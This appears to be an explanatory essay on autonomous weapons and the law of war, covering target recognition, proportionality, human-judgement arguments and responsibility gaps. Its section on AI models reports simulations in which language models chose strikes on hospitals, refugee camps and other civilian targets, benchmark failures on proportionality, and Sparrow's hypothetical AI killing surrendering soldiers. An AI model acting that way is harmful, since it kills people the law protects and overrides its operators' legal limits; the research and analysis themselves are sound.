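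Machines have also improved at common-sense reasoning, at least when working from written descriptions. A language model told that a man is running towards an explosion with a shovel can suggest that he may be going to dig people out. Doing this from shaky video, within seconds and on a computer small enough for a drone, is much harder. According to GIGA, the autonomous weapons that armies have used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan often cannot tell fighters from civilians in built-up areas. This is plausible, but GIGA gives no measured error rates, so it does not show how large the problem is or whether soldiers in the same streets do better.

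### Noticing surrender and wounds

Additional Protocol I protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. To apply this rule, an autonomous weapon needs sensor data on the person's hands, posture and any weapon he has, and a record of what he did in the preceding seconds.

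In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher described software that recognises gestures and intentions as in its infancy. Software that tracks body posture in video has since become common, so a system in 2026 could probably recognise raised hands in good light. Wounds are harder to detect. A soldier who lies still may be unconscious, asleep or taking aim, and the law protects him only if he is unconscious. A thermal camera may show much the same shape in all three cases. Groups are also difficult, because one soldier may wave a white cloth while the man beside him keeps shooting.

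Fighters could also exploit a weapon that always held its fire when it detected raised hands. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that weaker forces have feigned civilian or protected status for centuries, and that although this sometimes works, it has never made the weapons used against them unlawful. But if a trick works on one copy of a program, it will probably work on every copy, and an army might respond by making the weapon less likely to hold its fire when someone surrenders.

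Sharkey said that robots could not recognize wounded or surrendering fighters. The recent tests of AI models on the law of war do little to settle whether he is still right, because they describe each scene in words, so a model can read that a soldier has surrendered without having to recognize it for itself.

### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to reduce the harm from an attack by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, an attack near a school with 200 children might kill 50 of them with one bomb and all of them with another. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all.

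Schmitt and Thurnher agree that a machine could do the first part, estimating civilian casualties. American forces base this estimate on the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside them. The result of this calculation depends on the data. An estimate for the strike on Minab that relied on the outdated database entry would have left out the pupils. In American practice, the estimate determines only how senior the approving officer must be. That officer must still decide whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

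Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is harder because the two have no common unit. Suppose software predicts that an attack on a radio mast will kill five civilians, and scores the military advantage at 60 out of 100. It still needs a rule for how much advantage justifies a death. If the rule requires ten points per death, the limit is six deaths and the attack may go ahead, but if it requires twenty, the limit is three and the attack may not. The software calculates correctly in both cases, but the legal judgement is made by whoever chose the number of points required per death.

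The advantage also depends on the commander's plan and the state of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attack on a command post that is expected to kill five civilians. The attack brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy's forces are already in disarray. Destroying a bridge may be valuable if it stops enemy reinforcements, but harmful if the commander's own troops need to cross it the next morning. A language model can read a written plan, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in 2013. But commanders do not write down everything they intend, and plans change when the enemy moves.

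Developers would also struggle to find correct answers to train or test the software on. The law judges an attack by what the attacker reasonably expected. If a commander reasonably expected five deaths and fifteen people died, the attack was still proportionate as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. Records of an attack's results therefore don't show whether it was lawful. Developers could use the opinions of experienced officers and lawyers instead, but where those experts disagree, the software can at best imitate one side or the average.

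*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, traces the reliance on numbers in targeting back to the Vietnam War. It warns that over-reliance on computer models could displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. The danger remains even if an officer makes the final decision, because a precise figure on a screen can seem to settle whether an attack is proportionate when it only helps the officer judge that.

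### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building the law into the weapon with a program he called an "ethical governor". Before a robot fires, the program checks the planned attack against coded rules taken from the law of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them.

Suppose a robot selects an army truck as a target. The governor blocks the shot if its data place a hospital within the blast radius, and allows it if the nearest protected building is far enough away and no other rule forbids it. But if the robot's vision software has mistaken an ambulance for an army truck, the governor applies its rules to false information and may approve the attack.

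Sharkey's main criticism is that the governor was a "back-end system" that depended entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet developed. By itself it could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He adds that it had no way to work out how a legal principle applies in a particular situation or to resolve conflicts between rules. Systems that can identify tanks and many other vehicles now exist, so his criticism is weaker for those targets, but it remains a serious objection when the targets are people without uniforms. Because a governor can only block shots, it could still prevent some unlawful attacks by a weapon that an army was going to use anyway.

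Arkin was convinced that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers can. *Humanity at the Crossroads* (Ali and Ramamurthy, 2025) summarises the usual reasons, which are that fear and anger would not affect a machine's decisions, it would not tire, and it would have no instinct of self-preservation to make it shoot first. *Warfare* quotes a Pentagon official, Gordon Johnson, who said of robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Sharkey replies that all of this is also true of a landmine and his washing machine.

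Sharkey's joke shows that a weapon without fear must still be able to recognise whom to spare. If it can, the argument has some force. Schmitt and Thurnher point to Rwanda and the Balkans as places where unchecked emotions led to atrocities. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A robot could record everything it does, although the army that owns it would control the recording.

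The most practical version of the argument is that a machine can wait before firing. If a car drives towards a checkpoint at 15 metres a second, a soldier who first sees it 150 metres away and must decide before it is within 50 metres has less than seven seconds. A robot alone at the barrier could let the car reach it and fire only if someone attacked, which would spare a driver who was merely confused.

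This works only if commanders are willing to lose the robot and there are no soldiers behind it who need protection. It works just as well if a person operates the robot from a safe place. The argument therefore supports taking soldiers out of danger more than taking them out of the decision, except where a broken radio link makes remote control impossible.

### What AI models do with the law of war

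Recent tests suggest that language models know the rules well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. AI models drafted the questions and people checked them. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B, a small model, scored lowest, at 81.1%.

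The questions are easier than the decisions they describe. One concerns an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer only repeats the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive, so the model never has to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another is about a senior officer's financial disclosure form. A high score shows that a model can find the right rule, which is only the first step in applying it.

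Models also refuse most openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and some, including GPT-4o, refused over 98%. These violations were easy to recognise, but a real unlawful order is unlikely to be so obvious.

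A model that can state the law correctly may still violate it when pursuing another goal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. The list included messages, cyber operations and strikes on military targets, as well as strikes on a refugee camp, a hospital, a residential city, a religious gathering and a commercial airport.

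Every model chose to strike at least one of these civilian targets in some simulations, from 16.7% to 66.7% of them depending on the model. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90, out of a maximum of 252 actions. The options named the targets plainly, so a failure to recognise a hospital does not explain these choices. GPT-4o chose such strikes despite doing so well on the questions and the refusals. However, playing a hostile country may encourage ruthlessness, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave.

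*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks closer to real decisions. Its 136 scenarios are based on conflicts since 1945, with the real names removed, and include human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. Nine models each drafted a course of action for every scenario. Military law experts turned the legal principles into checklists, which a panel of three AI models used to judge the answers.

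| Model | Legal constraints it mentioned | Decisions that complied with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 70.1–78.3% | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models | 25.4–30.2% | 31.0–38.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites for 27%, and indiscriminate targeting of civilians for 19%. The large commercial models tended to misjudge proportionality in complicated cases, while the small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Li and colleagues infer from the link between the two columns that models break the law mainly because they overlook a constraint. That may be right, but stronger models could also be better at both. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering,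 their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

The weakness of the small models matters because a drone that loses its radio link has to rely on its own computer. On a laptop, these models took about half a minute per decision. Compressing them saved around ten seconds but made them much worse. Llama 3.2's compliance, for example, fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, made worse decisions when information was missing or contradictory. It scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical quality with full information, 0.74 when 40% of the sentences were missing, and 0.52 when 60% were. It scored 0.48 when contradictory reports replaced 40% of the information. These scores do not measure legality. But when details about civilians and terrain were missing, models often relied on comparing troop numbers and did not ask for more information or become more cautious. This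 matters legally because an attacker has a duty to verify the target, so missing information about civilians is a reason to hold fire.

The small differences between the leading models mean little. All three AI judges were among the models tested, and in a sample of 27 scenarios they agreed with human experts in only 85% to 93% of cases. Li and colleagues tested no human officers, so nobody can tell whether a trained staff would score above or below 92%. Companies have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

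### From test scores to the battlefield

Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that testing a model by itself reveals little about targeting. A model that performs acceptably in a fixed test may behave very differently when officers have to process thousands of its outputs, with only seconds for each. They want armies to test the whole system, including the data, screens, people, chain of command and speed of work, before using it.

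The US Department of Defense says that its centre for protecting civilians developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, and that this and an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that faster validation is not necessarily accurate. The centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

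They also find that the public evidence for AI reducing civilian casualties is poor and contested. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. This number is hard to reconcile with promises of precision, but it does not show whether AI increased or reduced the harm, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died in the same campaign without AI.

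Sharkey suspected in 2012 that identifying lawful targets as well as a human can, with common sense and awareness of the battlefield, might take more computation than any computer could feasibly do. Written scenarios cannot confirm or refute this. A better test would give officers and software the same live sensor feeds of people whose status the testers know, including actors who surrender, lie wounded or carry tools that look like weapons. It would use realistic proportions of civilians and fighters, and count both the people wrongly attacked and the targets missed.

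If software did well in such a test, armies might acquire new legal duties. Shoker and Dorsey argue that the legal standard for an attacker can rise when technology makes additional precautions feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise hold that an attacker must switch on any sensor that would help distinguish civilians who may be present. An army that had a reliable detector of civilians could therefore break the law by leaving it off, even if a person chose every target.

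## Whether the decision to kill must be a person's

Suppose an autonomous weapon passed such a test by wrongly attacking fewer people than trained soldiers did with the same sensors. Many people would still object to letting it choose whom to kill. Philosophers call this kind of objection deontological. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, define it as one that would count against these weapons even if they achieved a just cause with the fewest possible deaths on both sides.

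Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that no advance in engineering could remove and that would not also rule out driverless cars. They proposed that machines cannot exercise moral judgement and cannot act for the right reasons. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns appeal to the dignity of the people a weapon kills. The philosopher Robert Sparrow appeals to the respect that enemies owe each other.

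### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets out the argument about judgement. A robot follows a program, so it can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can codify that judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles. Nobody can do this, so robots cannot exercise moral judgement. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser turn this into an objection to autonomous weapons by adding the premise that those who fight must be moral agents. The premise comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how it is right to fight.

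The claim that nobody can codify moral judgement comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that however subtle a code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. For example, the rule "fire on anyone who brings a rifle to the checkpoint" may sound reasonable until a boy arrives to hand in a rifle he has found. An exception for people who hold the rifle by the barrel would spare him, but fighters would soon learn to hold their rifles that way.

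The step from programs to principles is weaker. As the post points out, a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone telling it which moral principles to follow. A trained system still runs on instructions, but these specify arithmetic on millions of numbers. "Codify" could mean stating the principles in words, in which case a machine may not need anyone to codify moral judgement. It could also mean reproducing the judgement by any computation at all, but McDowell's argument doesn't show that this is impossible, because it concerns rules that a person could write down. The larger argument therefore seems to work only if "codify" changes its meaning partway through.

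Miller (2025) replies that a sensor cannot measure innocence or membership of an armed group, so a weapon can respond only to physical stand-ins for them. This applies to learning systems too. Such a system might learn to shoot only at armed two-legged figures in light blue uniforms with nobody else close by. More training would make it better at applying these stand-ins, but it would not learn what innocence is. Miller also thinks no set of stand-ins is likely to match the judgement of a competent and responsible soldier.

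That last claim is a prediction, and tests could prove it wrong. Soldiers also have to judge innocence from clothes, posture and behaviour, so relying on visible signs does not by itself disqualify a machine. Miller's other point, that a machine would not understand innocence even if its choices matched a good soldier's, may well be true. But that objection is no longer about rules, and its defenders have to explain why understanding matters when the choices are the same.

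Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers, which makes the question harder to avoid. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, a practical mistake if he reacts too late, and a moral mistake if he knows the facts but weighs them wrongly. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a slow soldier with sound moral judgement who chooses the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that chooses the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's main answer is that people who kill in war must do so for the right reasons.

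### Killing for the right reasons

A soldier might shoot an enemy because the enemy is a fighter who threatens others, or because he hates the enemy's race. The victim may be a lawful target in both cases, yet most people think worse of the second killing, and few would want an army to deliberately recruit soldiers who kill out of racial hatred. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude that reasons matter as well as results. Acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. If machines lack such states, they cannot kill for the right reasons.

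Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped devise this argument, now say that it "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act out of hatred or revenge either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

The argument may also imply that much of the killing ordinary soldiers do is wrong. A frightened conscript who fires because his sergeant shouted has not thought about whether the man in front of him may be killed. If every killing must be done for the right reasons, his is wrong even if the target was lawful. Skerker and colleagues therefore hold that the capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, whether or not the soldier uses it. The conscript meets this standard because he could have stopped to think, which the machine could not do. But this raises the question of what good an unused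 capacity does for the person he shoots.

Landmines present a different difficulty. An ordinary mine does not act for reasons, but the soldier who lays it does, and so does a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish the two cases by saying that the autonomous weapon chooses its victims. They accept the awkward consequence that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to a moral objection that a crude mine is not. They would weigh this objection against the lives of the children the better mine would spare, which is sensible but means that the objection can be outweighed.

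### What the victim is owed

In the 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns told the United Nations that robots should perhaps not have the power of life and death over human beings, regardless of whether they could obey the law. Heyns (2017) developed the argument from the human rights rule against taking life arbitrarily. Asaro had argued that the law of war allows people to use lethal force only after human deliberation, and that nobody can delegate a power they do not have. Since people have no authority to kill without deliberating, they cannot give a machine that authority. On this argument, a death that results from a machine's choice is arbitrary, even if the victim was an enemy soldier whom a person could lawfully have shot.

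This legal argument rests on a claim about dignity. On this view, each person is separate and irreplaceable, and someone who takes a life should understand what it means to do so. A machine cannot die or understand death, so it treats its target as an object to destroy.

Heyns compares autonomous weapons with a mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object when a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, because no judge considers whether a particular defendant should. People who program or activate an autonomous weapon likewise decide about cases they have not yet seen.

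One objection is that a machine is less arbitrary than a person because it treats like cases alike. MacIntosh, who defends autonomous weapons, thinks robots could enforce the law without bias and so perfect the rule of law. Heyns answers that war seldom presents the same situation twice, and that consistency is not always a virtue, since genocide is also consistent.

The comparison with a court has a more serious weakness. A judge examines what one defendant has done, but the law of war lets armies kill people because of the group they belong to. An army may lawfully kill a soldier asleep in a barracks because he wears a uniform, without anyone considering him as an individual. Heyns acknowledges that commanders may target categories of people. If dignity ruled this out, most bombing and artillery fire would violate it. But if dignity requires only that a person decide to attack the barracks,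 it gives each victim fairly little protection.

Heyns argues that a victim loses something when a machine makes the choice to kill, even if fewer people die. The most concrete loss he identifies is the hope of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged American bomber that he could easily and legally have shot down, but he escorted it to safety instead. Heyns argues that autonomous weapons remove this possibility. If their makers set them to use all the force the law allows, they will kill people whom a human being might have spared.

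This argument is strong when the attacker can see the victim, but a soldier under shellfire cannot appeal to a gunner 20 kilometres away. Heyns admits that many targets today have no real chance to make such an appeal, but replies that hope has never been completely excluded. A programmer could also make a weapon hold its fire more often than the law requires. The bomber's crew would have survived an encounter with such a weapon, though Heyns would not call this mercy.

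### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's 2016 argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat each other as persons even in war. An attacker does this by recognising what makes the other person a legitimate target, such as his decision to fight. Sparrow argues that when a machine decides, this relationship between persons is missing because in an important sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die, and he calls this profoundly disrespectful.

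Sparrow recognises that one could equally regard the weapon as a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates does not know whom she will kill either. If the machine were instead a full moral agent, it could have its own relationship with the target. The objection works only if the weapon is independent enough to interrupt the officer's relationship with the people she kills, but not independent enough to have a relationship with them itself.

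*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel was mainly concerned with why someone becomes a target. A machine that attacked only combatants would meet that concern better than soldiers who also hit bystanders.

Sparrow therefore relies partly on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but it is still wrong because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone likewise expresses contempt because most people see it that way, and he cites a survey showing public hostility to the idea. This argument avoids the problem about tools. However, people may grow used to autonomous weapons, and using them would then express less contempt. Skerker and colleagues also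 point out that poison gas and other weapons widely regarded as evil in themselves cause needless suffering, whereas a missile does the same damage whether a person or a machine selects the target.

Skerker and colleagues propose a different basis for the objection, which they call the martial contract. When people join an army, they accept that enemy soldiers may try to kill them, and they gain the same permission in return. A person can give this permission only to someone who can have moral duties, which requires understanding the value of a life. A machine cannot understand this, they argue, because it has no life of its own to value. An officer who sends a machine to kill therefore hands on a permission that was given only to the officer, like an accountant who is allowed to read a client's confidential papers and passes them to another firm. They think an army would likewise wrong its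 enemies by sending trained dogs or children to kill them.

This explains why a capacity could matter even when it goes unused, since a thoughtless conscript belongs to the class of people given permission to kill and a machine does not. It also distinguishes autonomous weapons from long-range ones, because a missile officer on a submarine personally chooses the target and can understand what that choice means.

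But nobody signs the martial contract, so its terms are open to dispute. A soldier who could choose might well prefer an enemy machine that always accepted surrender to frightened men who sometimes shot prisoners. The account covers only volunteers and defers the argument about conscripts, a large omission, since so many soldiers have no choice about fighting. One of the three philosophers even admits to finding being killed by a robot no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

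### The case for the machine

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Their case for autonomous weapons is that if two ways of carrying out a justified attack achieve the same result and one wrongly kills fewer people, anyone who chooses the other is choosing additional deaths. The reason for that choice may be admirable, but the people who die because of it have not agreed to give up their lives for it. This argument does not require machines to be perfect or to have any moral understanding.

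Autonomous weapons must be compared with real soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, takes the average soldier as his standard and relies mainly on a US Army medical survey from the Iraq war. The number of war crimes that soldiers admitted, or saw and did not report, was "staggering". A contribution to *The Case for Banning Killer Robots* argues instead for research into such machines, and says that anyone who finds the present level of civilian deaths unacceptable should look for technology that reduces it.

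Soldiers' lives also count. Strawser, who helped to devise the objection about right reasons, had argued in 2010 that commanders should not expose their troops to deadly risks for no gain. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) holds that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons, even leaving aside cost and military rivalry. It concludes only that states should not ban them yet, not that armies should use them.

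One reply is that the average soldier is the wrong standard for a machine. Sparrow observes that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Heyns would also hold machines to a higher standard, partly because armies tend to judge their own soldiers leniently. The reply is right about excuses, but it doesn't help a commander who must choose between sending average soldiers and sending the machine.

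A better reply is that autonomous weapons might lead armies to attack more often. Skerker and colleagues mention the worry that these weapons might make political leaders more willing to use force. If a machine wrongly kills 6 people per mission and a human unit 10, the machine loses its advantage once using it leads to about 67% more missions. Ten missions by the unit would wrongly kill 100 people, and 17 by the machine would kill 102. Nobody knows whether the increase would be that large, but a consequentialist has to take that possibility into account.

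Asaro replies that the choice between soldiers and machines leaves out a third option. If software recognises civilians better than soldiers do, an army can use it to advise the person who decides whether to kill.

### Ten deaths or six

Suppose an army can send either a human unit or a machine to drive enemy forces out of a village. Either would succeed and would lawfully kill 50 enemy fighters. The human unit would also wrongly kill 10 civilians, and the machine 6.

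| Reason given | Which to send | What its supporters must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest wrongful deaths | The machine | It makes no difference whether anything understands that it is killing |
| Moral judgement | Unclear, because the argument does not say how much judgement is worth | More civilians may die if judgement has priority |
| Right reasons | The unit, unless saving four lives outweighs the objection | Some members of the unit may kill for bad reasons |
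| Dignity | The unit | Four more civilians die, although many victims may have had no real chance of mercy |
| Respect, as Sparrow understands it | The unit | The answer may change with public opinion |
| The martial contract | Skerker and colleagues do not say whether their objection outweighs the lives saved | The 50 fighters are wronged if the machine kills them, but not if the unit does |

On the contract view, the army wrongs 10 people if it sends the unit and 56 if it sends the machine. These wrongs need not be equally serious. Suppose that having a machine choose the victim adds a wrong that is some fraction as serious as a wrongful death. The machine's total is then 6 plus 56 times that fraction. This equals the unit's 10 when the fraction is 4/56, or about 7%, so anyone who puts the added wrong higher should send the unit. If the mission involved no fighters, the fraction would have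 to exceed two thirds. Heyns would reject the whole calculation, since he denies that limits on force are "simply a numbers game". But someone who believes that the objection is real and can be outweighed has to make an estimate like this, and none of these philosophers offers one.

It also matters who the victims are. If the machine's 6 victims would have been among the unit's 10, sending the machine saves 4 people and kills no one who would otherwise have lived. If they are 6 different people, sending it saves 10 and kills 6 who would have lived, and those 6 can complain that the army sacrificed them for others. But nobody knows beforehand who will die. If 1,000 civilians live in the village and all face the same danger, each has a 1% chance of dying if the army sends the unit and a 0.6% chance if it sends the machine, so each has a reason to prefer the machine.

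This argument for the machine does not rely on adding up deaths. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also avoid such sums in defending autonomous weapons, because they think just war theory does not add up benefits and harms across people. Sparrow objects to appeals to what civilians prefer, since people who must choose between two threats have not freely consented to either. He is right that the villagers' preference doesn't justify the attack, but if the attack will happen anyway, their preference is a good reason to send the machine.

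Asaro's third possibility may be better than both. Suppose the unit's 10 wrongful killings consist of 7 empirical mistakes, 2 practical ones and 1 moral one, while the machine's 6 consist of 1 empirical mistake and 5 moral ones. If the machine needed a person's approval before each shot, and that person caught four of the five moral mistakes, it would wrongly kill 2 people. A careless person who caught only one would still cut the total from 6 to 5. These figures assume that the radio link works, that the person has enough time, and that the person never overrules the machine when it is right to hold fire. The hard choice between 10 wrongful killings and 6 arises mainly where the link fails or the attack is too fast for anyone to review.

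### A decision for each strike or one at launch

When an artillery officer identifies an enemy position and orders 30 shells onto it, that one decision is generally taken to cover every shell. Heyns accepts this, requiring deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". But he also criticises people who activate an autonomous weapon for deciding about hypothetical situations. The two statements are compatible if the person must have considered the particular attack, which the artillery officer has done and someone who releases a weapon to look for enemies across a district has not.

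The ICRC takes a similar position in a 2018 post on the ethics of these weapons. It holds that there must be a close connection between what the user intended and the specific attack that follows, and that it is not enough for people to have developed and activated the weapon. This requirement allows some autonomy within tight limits, but the ICRC thinks it may rule out weapons that target people directly, where worries about dignity and responsibility are greatest. Miller would prohibit weapons with no human on the loop, but accepts that some with a supervisor may be permissible under restrictive conditions.

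For Skerker and colleagues, whether a person must make the decision to kill depends on how sophisticated the weapon is. They grant that a simple weapon is only a tool a person uses to kill, so a person's decision at launch is enough. They object to advanced machines that can follow the rules of war and choose their own targets. Oddly, this means that improving an acceptable weapon so that it can spare civilians may make it unacceptable. An army could avoid the objection by using the cruder weapon, provided it kept that weapon away from civilians.

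None of these arguments requires a person to approve every shot, but those from dignity and respect require someone to decide whether to attack an identifiable target in circumstances she understands. A decision at launch can meet this condition if little will change before the strike. For example, if a commander has found one radar truck in an empty field and her munition will reach it in a minute, she can decide at launch whether to kill its crew. If the munition will instead spend two hours searching for any radar truck, she cannot decide this in the same way, because she does not know who the crew are or where they will be.

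On a stricter view, which MacIntosh describes in order to oppose it, a person must decide at the last moment when anyone could still reconsider. For an artillery shell, that moment is when the gun fires, but for a munition with a radio link it is just before the dive, so deciding only at launch would not be enough. If the munition has no link, the last moment is the launch, so an army could satisfy the rule by removing the radio. To prevent this, the rule would also have to limit how long a weapon may fly beyond anyone's control.

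## Who answers for a wrongful death

Investigators can ask a soldier who shoots an ambulance driver what he saw and why he fired. But if a loitering munition destroys the ambulance, perhaps nobody chose to attack it. The engineers wrote software to recognise army trucks, the commander sent the munition to find some, and the software mistook the ambulance for one. A responsibility gap exists when a machine's decision comes between people's actions and a harm, making it unfair to hold any of them responsible.

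Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, Matthias observed that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products but cannot foresee what an autonomous machine will do, so society must either ban the machine or accept the gap. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines a case in which an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows the soldiers want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried for the killings.

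The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. A machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares holding the programmers responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

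Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to punish a commander for a wrongful death caused by a machine that really chooses its own targets, because her orders influence its actions without determining them. He accepts that a commander using the weapons of 2007 took a risk, like an artillery officer who knows that some shells land off target.

Punishing an autonomous weapon makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people take seriously. If it could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

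Sparrow's last premise is that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that armies owe their enemies this respect, that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that courts cannot enforce the rules of war without a defendant. He allows for accidents, but concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

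Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that is independent enough that its commander doesn't control it, but not developed enough to be blamed itself. He thinks child soldiers are in a similar position. A munition that mistakes an ambulance for a truck is much simpler than such a machine, and by his own account it resembles artillery. With today's weapons, blame is hard to assign mostly because legal responsibility depends on what people knew and intended, and several people may each have known only part of what mattered.

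### Blame, guilt and liability

Whether anyone is responsible for the ambulance depends on the kind of responsibility.

| Kind | What it requires | Effect of the machine's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Someone could have foreseen and prevented the harm, and has no good excuse | Weakens it if the machine is unpredictable |
| Criminal guilt | A forbidden act and a guilty mind, usually intent or knowledge | Often removes the guilty mind |
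| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that a superior failed to prevent or punish | May leave no crime and no subordinate |
| State liability | A breach of international law by a state's armed forces or other organs | Very little |

A state remains liable for a wrongful death caused by its army's autonomous weapon because the army's conduct counts as the state's, whatever carried out the act. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) make this point about cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, but the rule also covers munitions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) likewise concludes that autonomy disrupts only the responsibility of individuals.

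Victims are not guaranteed redress, because someone must show that the attack broke the law. An honest mistake made after every feasible precaution may not have broken it. In *Human Beings and Human Doings*, Jaymanne (2025) wants the International Court of Justice to rule on autonomous weapons, either in a dispute between states or in an advisory opinion like the one it gave on nuclear weapons in 1996. Neither procedure would let a victim's family bring a case.

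A state can also accept liability abroad without telling its own public. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. At most one of the six bodies they examined could lawfully receive that notice today.

### The ambulance

Suppose a munition searches a road for army trucks at dusk and destroys a civilian ambulance, killing the driver, a nurse and a patient. The manufacturer's tests had shown that in poor light the software mistakes one ambulance in 50 for a truck. An engineer reported this to the army, but the official who wrote the manual left it out.

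The engineer intended no harm, but she knew about the flaw and could have programmed the munition to hold fire in poor light. Since she disclosed the flaw, much of the responsibility passes to the army. A war crimes charge against her would probably fail anyway, because negligence is generally not enough, as Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*. The charge would be more likely to succeed if she had deliberately helped to hide the flaw. In one of Coco's examples, a data analyst conceals a system's false alarms, an engineer overrides its safeguards and a general authorises the strike, all deliberately, and all three are guilty.

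Other engineers may be hard to find. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's Arrow system was first used operationally 35 years after work on it began.

The official also knew about the flaw and could have prevented the deaths by adding one sentence to the manual. He may deserve more moral blame than anyone else. But he was careless and did not intend an attack on civilians, so he is more likely to face discipline or a charge under national law than an international trial.

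The commander intended to destroy trucks. She could have waited until morning, but nothing in the manual gave her a reason to. Her legal position would be much worse if she had known about earlier mistakes. Coco describes a general who dismisses reports of such mistakes and releases an autonomous weapon in a city, where it destroys a school. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, meaning acceptance of a known risk, can be enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent, or awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events, so it might not treat the same launch as a crime.

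The operator knew less than anyone else involved. He received an alert six seconds before impact, with a blurred picture labelled "truck" and a button to abort.

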